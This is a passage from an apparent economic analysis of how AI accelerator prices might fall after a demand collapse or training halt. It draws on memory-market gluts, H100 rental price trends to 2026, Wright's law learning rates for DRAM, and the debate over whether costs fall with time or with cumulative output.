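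Memory prices fell further. The contract price of a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip dropped from $3.41 in early 2022 to $1.30 in September 2023, so a dollar bought 2.6 times as much memory. Micron's gross margin fell from 46.7% to −32.7%, though it would have been about 6% without a write-down of unsold inventory. Memory makers responded by cutting production and investment, and prices rose again.

Neither industry is a close match for AI chips. Memory makers sell nearly identical products, so buyers can switch to whoever is cheapest. Nvidia's customers have software written for its GPUs, which would help the company hold its prices and make fewer chips instead. But gaming revenue fell by about half in these gluts, while a return to early 2023 levels would cut spending on accelerators by 94%. A margin of 40% is therefore plausible in a collapse, but Nvidia's history suggests that a milder slump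 would bring a much smaller and probably temporary discount.

### Rental prices to late 2026

Rental prices respond to changes in demand faster than purchase prices, which large customers negotiate in private. The table shows the hourly rental price of one H100, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

| Period | Index of all rental prices | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
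| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the middle of the contract range fell by 43% because supply grew and newer chips competed, even though spending on AI was growing quickly. Contract prices then rose by almost 40% in five months, which SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes as part of a wider shortage of everything from memory to gas turbines. The broader index barely moved, probably because it gives more weight to large cloud companies. By February 2026, nobody could rent an H100 on demand at any listed price.

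The shortage may now be ending. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported on 30 November that GPU rents had risen during the year while token prices plunged. Companies were using more AI, but their spending on it had slowed sharply. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, writes that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by about 29%.

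A few weeks of falling rents suggest how a training halt might affect prices, though they are not a collapse and Nvidia still expects record revenue. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* already see start-ups trying to offload capacity. In a halt, the largest laboratories would do the same with their training clusters, and rents would drop until companies running existing models had absorbed the extra chips.

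### Wright's law

Once margins have fallen as far as they can, further price cuts have to come from lower production costs. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law gives the unit cost after a cumulative output of Q as

c(Q) = c₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^−b,

where c₀ is the cost when cumulative output was Q₀. The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^−b. A learning rate of 20% means that b is about 0.32.

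*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied factories getting better at building one design. Later researchers applied the formula to whole industries, where new designs also reduce costs. *From Sputnik to Starship* calls these broader relationships experience curves. In its data on rockets, a 1% increase in the total payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, which implies a learning rate of 21%.

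### Learning rates for DRAM

The best-known estimates for chips come from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which used quarterly shipments from 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM. Learning rates ranged from 10 to 27% and averaged 20%. Much of the learning was in better yields. As many as 90% of a new chip's first dies could be faulty, but that share could fall below 10% once the factory had enough experience.

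Companies learned about three times as much from making a chip themselves as from a rival making one. They carried little of this learning over to the next generation of chips, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations.

The main weakness of these estimates is that economists have to infer costs from prices, because companies keep their costs secret. Irwin and Klenow assumed that a company's margin equals its market share divided by 1.8, a typical estimate of how strongly DRAM buyers respond to price. A company with the whole market then has a margin of 56%, while one with a tenth of the market has a margin of 6%. If a chip's only maker gains nine rivals of equal size, the price falls by more than half even if nobody's costs change. Studies that treat price as cost wrongly attribute this drop to learning.

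A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for companies that make several kinds of chip at once. It also found that learning was strongest early in a product's life.

### Costs when output is flat or falling

Suppose factories have made two million chips, one million of them in the past year, and the learning rate is 20%. If they make another million next year, cumulative output grows by half and the unit cost falls by 12%:

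(3 ÷ 2)^−0.32 = 0.88

The following year's million raises the total by only a third, so the cost falls by 9%. If output drops by 90%, to 100,000 chips, the total grows by 5% and the cost falls by less than 2%.

| Yearly output after the boom | Fall in cost, year 1 | Fall in cost, year 2 | Fall in cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 20% | 20% | 89% |
| Stays flat | 12% | 9% | 44% |
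| Drops by 90% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 12% |

With output down by 90%, factories need ten years to learn as much as they would in one year of flat production.

Unit costs could rise more for new designs than for old ones, because little learning carries over between generations. If learning starts over with every generation and factories make a tenth as many chips of each, cumulative output goes through 3.3 fewer doublings. The final unit cost would then be 2.1 times as high at a 20% learning rate, and between 1.4 and 2.8 times as high across Irwin and Klenow's range of learning rates.

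### Evidence for HBM and accelerators

There is too little public data for similar estimates of learning in HBM or accelerators. HBM's price per gigabyte is rising along with its volume, so a curve fitted to prices would show no learning. Memory makers' costs may still be falling, but their growing profits would keep that from showing in prices.

Packaging is the clearest case of learning in AI chips. Epoch AI notes that early Blackwell packages often failed and that yields have since improved. But yields cannot exceed 100%, which limits the remaining savings. If every package worked, the B200 would cost $1,000 less to make, and if every processor die were usable, another $360 less. Together, these savings equal 21% of the production cost, about as much as one doubling of output would save at DRAM's average learning rate. Larger savings would have to come from cheaper memory and packaging,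 or from a new design.

Comparing the H100 with the B200 gives a rough check on the gain from new designs. The analyst estimates of production cost, $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200, imply that cost per FP16 FLOP/s fell by about 23%. Cumulative output of accelerators must have doubled more than once between the two launches, so the decline was less than 20% per doubling. However, the comparison covers only two chips and leaves out the B200's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

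### Time or volume?

The usual objection to learning curves is that costs might fall because technology improves over time, regardless of output. When output grows exponentially, the two explanations fit the data equally well. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that if cost falls at a rate m and cumulative output grows at a rate g, then cost also follows Wright's law with b = m ÷ g.

AI chips have the same problem. If their cumulative output had doubled every year, growth of 40.8% a year in performance per dollar would look exactly like a learning rate of 29%. If demand then collapsed and output fell by 90%, performance per dollar would still rise 31-fold in ten years if the gains depend on time, but by just 22% if they depend only on volume.

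Statistical tests have not settled whether costs fall with cumulative production or with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including DRAM and beer, for *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each formula to the early years and used it to predict the later ones. Wright's law predicted best, but an exponential trend in time was almost as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 study by Harald Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after accounting for time and current output.

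Supporters of learning curves can reply that time was a good predictor in these tests because sales were nearly always growing. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data, so the tests provide little evidence about an industry that loses most of its customers. Chips also improve only if someone pays engineers to work on them, and research budgets usually grow with sales, so even a steady trend over time may depend on demand.

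Comparing companies also helps, because several companies can make the same chip at the same time with different amounts of experience. Irwin and Klenow could make this comparison with their data, but they inferred each company's costs partly from its market share, so any other reason for a company's success could look like learning.

War production offers a cleaner test, since governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because they had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War and attributed falling costs about equally to experience and to time. If the same split applied to AI chips, performance per dollar would still grow about 19% a year, or 5.5-fold in ten years, with almost no production. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a collapse, because wartime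 factories had generous funding for improvements throughout.
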